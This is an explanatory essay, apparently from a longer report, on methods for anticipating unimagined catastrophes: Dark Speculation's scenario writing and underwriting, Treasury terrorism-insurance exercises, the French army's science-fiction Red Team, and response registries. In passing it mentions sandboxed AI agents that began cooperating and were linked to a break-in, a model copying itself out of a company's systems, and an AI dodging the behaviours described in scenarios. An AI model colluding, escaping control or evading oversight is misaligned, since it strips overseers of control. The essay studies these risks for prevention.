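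A company can cope with a bad forecast if it tests its models often and prepares its safeguards early. OpenAI tested Astra before releasing it, but had left the safeguards for a Critical model until later. The forecasts Todd scored also answered only questions that somebody had thought to ask, such as how well AI would do on a particular test. None of the forecasts he describes was about whether agents in separate sandboxes would start working together.

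## Proposals for finding dangers nobody has described

Several groups have looked for ways to come up with questions that forecasters do not think to ask. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group invent detailed AI catastrophes and another estimate how likely and costly each would be. The French defence ministry has hired science-fiction writers to imagine future threats. Other researchers propose putting more effort into responding well to failures that nobody predicted.

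### Seen, imagined and unimagined events

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have so far only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined.

Most safety regulators work mainly with known harms whose frequency is uncertain. If a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, and the regulator mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody has yet described some of the possible harms.

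People tend to fill this gap from experience, assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the *Lucretius problem*, after the Roman poet. The assumption is even less reliable when the record is short. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 61% chance of not happening in fifty years, and the public has had ChatGPT for only four years.

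A formal list of dangers can have the same gap. In 1988 the US nuclear regulator told power plants to examine their weak points, including their vulnerability to earthquakes and windstorms. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) notes that these examinations did not cover deliberate attacks. The regulator ordered new security measures after 11 September 2001.

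### An invented bomb in Atlanta

Carpenter and colleagues take their main example from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few attacks for that. So every year since 2017, the Treasury has described a hypothetical attack and asked insurers what it would cost them.

In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for workers in the area.

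The table adds up the answers to four of these exercises. The last two come from the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

| Exercise | Place | Estimated insured losses | Treasury's share | Treasury payments to larger US insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion | none |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion | none |
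| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | none |
| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.1 billion |

The Ashburn scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres, and its cyber effects caused about $13 billion of the losses. It was the only one of the four scenarios in which larger US insurers would have needed the Treasury's help. The Treasury could have repeated the Atlanta exercise in other cities without learning this.

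The Treasury asks only what an attack would cost. Carpenter and colleagues also want to know how likely one is, which is harder. Insurers know which buildings they cover, and engineers know roughly what a bomb does to a building, but neither has much basis for estimating how often bombings will happen.

Insurers estimate how often cyber attacks will happen. The Federal Insurance Office used a commercial model to estimate what 23 small insurers would lose on their policies if a ransomware attack hit an email provider. The estimated losses were $51.6 million in a one-in-20-year event and over $1.7 billion in a one-in-1,000-year event. Cyber insurers can check their models against real claims, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes.

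### Writing and pricing catastrophes

Under the proposal, an agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes one detailed story about a catastrophe. It sends the story to underwriters, who decide which risks an insurance company accepts and at what price. They estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. They also update their estimates for past disasters. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes the result with the story, and starts on the next story. Governments and AI companies can then use the totals in their decisions.

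A useful story includes a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Working through the plot suggests monitoring AI models for such requests and having security agencies check laboratories when one appears. This could be worth doing even if people can't agree on how likely the attack is.

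Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance formula for the total loss:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

- X(t) is the total loss from catastrophes between now and time t.
- N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period. They arrive at random at a steady average rate, written λ, so a quiet decade makes the next year neither safer nor more dangerous.
- Z₁ is the loss from the first catastrophe, Z₂ the loss from the second, and so on up to the last. Each loss is random and independent of the others, with an average written ξ.

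The average total loss over t years is λ × ξ × t.

Suppose ten kinds of catastrophe each happen once in a hundred years on average, and each causes a loss of 100. The average loss is 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 a year. An analyst who counts only the two kinds that have already happened estimates 2 a year. If writers imagine three more kinds and underwriters price them correctly, the estimate rises to 5.

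The analyst might have thought of some of these without help, and Carpenter and colleagues call that share of the imagined risk π. If π is one third, the analyst's own estimate is 3, and the exercise adds only 2.

The example has ten kinds of catastrophe, but a real agency would not know the total. After raising its estimate from 2 to 5, it might think it had nearly finished when half the risk was still missing from its estimate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this danger of overconfidence. They also advise an agency to keep going as long as the next story is likely to be worth more than it costs, but a story nobody has thought of yet is hard to value.

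The estimates also have to be roughly right. If the underwriters thought the three imagined catastrophes would each happen once in ten years, the total would be 32, much further from the true figure of 10 than the original estimate of 2. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of losses, but they assume that these average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have not happened.

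### When detail makes a story convincing

There is also a psychological reason to expect bad estimates. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on the *conjunction fallacy*, their name for judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

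Another of their experiments is closer to an underwriter's work. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and the other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a break. Adding the invasion made the predicted event less likely, but it gave the analysts a reason to believe that relations would break down.

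Detailed catastrophe stories seem especially likely to produce this mistake. The Atlanta scenario specifies a street corner and an hour, so the chance of exactly that attack is practically zero. A literal-minded underwriter would price it at nothing, while one who found the details convincing might price it far too high. To get a useful estimate, the agency would have to ask explicitly for one that covers all similar bombs in American cities.

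Carpenter and colleagues similarly worry that a frightening story could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology because of an event that will almost certainly never happen. They would keep the writers and underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can assess each story sceptically and give it a low probability if it deserves one.

This should help with writers who become attached to their own plots. But the analysts in Istanbul had not written the scenarios they judged, and they still made the mistake. Carpenter and colleagues assume, but do not show, that underwriters are good at marking down the most extreme stories, and their argument works only if this is true. An agency could check by giving some underwriters the full story and others only the event. If those who read the full story gave the higher probability, the agency would know that the details had misled them.

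Underwriters could also be too sceptical. The aviation security analysts who described a suicide hijacking in 1999 ranked it as unlikely, and a separate group of underwriters might have done the same. Scenario writing can turn a danger nobody has imagined into one experts have dismissed, which is still some progress because other people can then argue with the experts' reasons.

### Science-fiction writers in the French defence ministry

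In 2019, the French defense ministry set up a Red Team, which here means a group of writers rather than people attacking an AI model. Defense News' *French sci-fi writers set out to scare the military establishment* (2021) describes how the team's ten writers and artists worked with scientists and military experts to imagine threats France could face between 2030 and 2060.

They produced eight scenarios over three seasons, according to the *Bilan d'activités 2024*, an annual report from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' innovation agency. One of the first was about a nation of pirates. Another, summarised by PSL, a university in Paris, was about an "ecosystem war" in which soldiers have to operate in parts of the natural world made deadly by genetic engineering gone wrong. Others dealt with brain implants and a private rush into space.

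These stories are unlike the last war. *The French army's Red Team program*, an academic article, describes the project as turning the army towards the future more than towards past battles. A solution to the Lucretius problem would have to do roughly the same.

It is much harder to tell whether the stories changed anything. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces credits the Red Team with helping to guide its work on innovation and strategy. Its 2024 report says that planners based discussions on the scenarios and that the project encouraged creativity among decision-makers. The ministry names no weapon, budget or plan that changed as a result in these accounts. Part of the work is secret, so it may have had effects that outsiders cannot see.

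The exploratory phase ended in June 2023, and the ministry was satisfied enough to announce a successor, called RADAR, in November 2024. RADAR's members, who include people from industry, have begun working out how a scenario about a bacterium that destroys plastic would affect French industry and health. This is closer to what Carpenter and colleagues have in mind, though the ministry mentions no estimates of likelihood or cost.

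In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, the political scientist Sangar (2025) fears that stories like the Red Team's teach the public to accept a more powerful army. In one scenario, people retreat into "safe spheres", online communities with their own versions of reality. Civilian institutions can do nothing, and the army saves the country by dismantling the spheres. The book of the Red Team's first season became a bestseller.

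Sangar shows what the stories contain and how the press received them, but does not measure whether they changed anybody's opinion. The criticism also matters for finding dangers, because a defence ministry that asks for threats to the nation will probably get threats an army can fight, and may hear less about dangers from its own weapons. An AI company that commissioned stories about its own models could similarly overlook some dangers. Partly for this reason, Carpenter and colleagues recommend using varied teams of writers and auditing how they choose their scenarios.

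Both projects also face a dilemma over secrecy. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the French innovation agency, told a conference in 2021 that the Red Team's new topics were classified because "we don't want to expose our vulnerabilities or give ideas to our opponents". Carpenter and colleagues want to publish each story so that others can use it, but they accept that attackers might learn from it. An AI system with harmful aims might also avoid the behaviour described in the stories and try something else, so they suggest keeping some stories private. Fewer people could then spot a mistake or add a missing danger.

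### Planning for failures nobody predicted

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, assumes that some dangers will probably get through whatever anyone does. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly focus on prevention, and even prevention that works 99% of the time will sometimes fail.

*Robust decision making* is one method for planning under this kind of uncertainty. Planners usually forecast the future and choose the best plan for it. In robust decision making, they test each plan against hundreds of possible futures to find where it fails, and look for actions that work reasonably well in most of them. People who disagree about what will happen can still agree on such an action.

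Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but does nothing obviously dangerous afterwards. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and for plans that conflicted. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

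Other fields already have parts of such a system. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so people do not have to agree on terms during an emergency.

The registry still depends on somebody writing the scenarios, so it is limited by what people can imagine. But a response can be useful even when the scenario is wrong. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had agreed before July 2026 to call each other's security teams about any suspicious link, they might have traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents sooner, even if nobody had imagined agents sharing a message board.

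Companies have little reason to set this up on their own. Each would pay for its own preparations, while everyone would share the benefits, and a published promise to act would limit its managers' freedom later. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for dangers that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to carry out a response plan.

### Testing the proposals

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on each stage of managing these risks. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the other software connected to it. Researchers are publishing more lists of possible harms, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

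Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have a short list of open problems because researchers understand it too poorly to say what the problems are. Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems they found by cause, separating disagreements about the science from conflicts with established risk management and from failures to do what people already agree on. The failure to list misuse scenarios seems to belong mostly in the last group, since a company can start a list without waiting for better science. Estimating how likely each scenario is is also a scientific problem.

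Carpenter and colleagues give a mathematical argument for their method, but no results from using it on AI. They write that the best way to prove them wrong is to try it and see whether it is useless. Researchers could do this without waiting for a catastrophe, because AI companies are already investigating thousands of smaller incidents. A group of writers and underwriters could record its scenarios and estimates now and compare them with the following year's incidents. A second group could do the same without the stories, to show how much people would have foreseen anyway.
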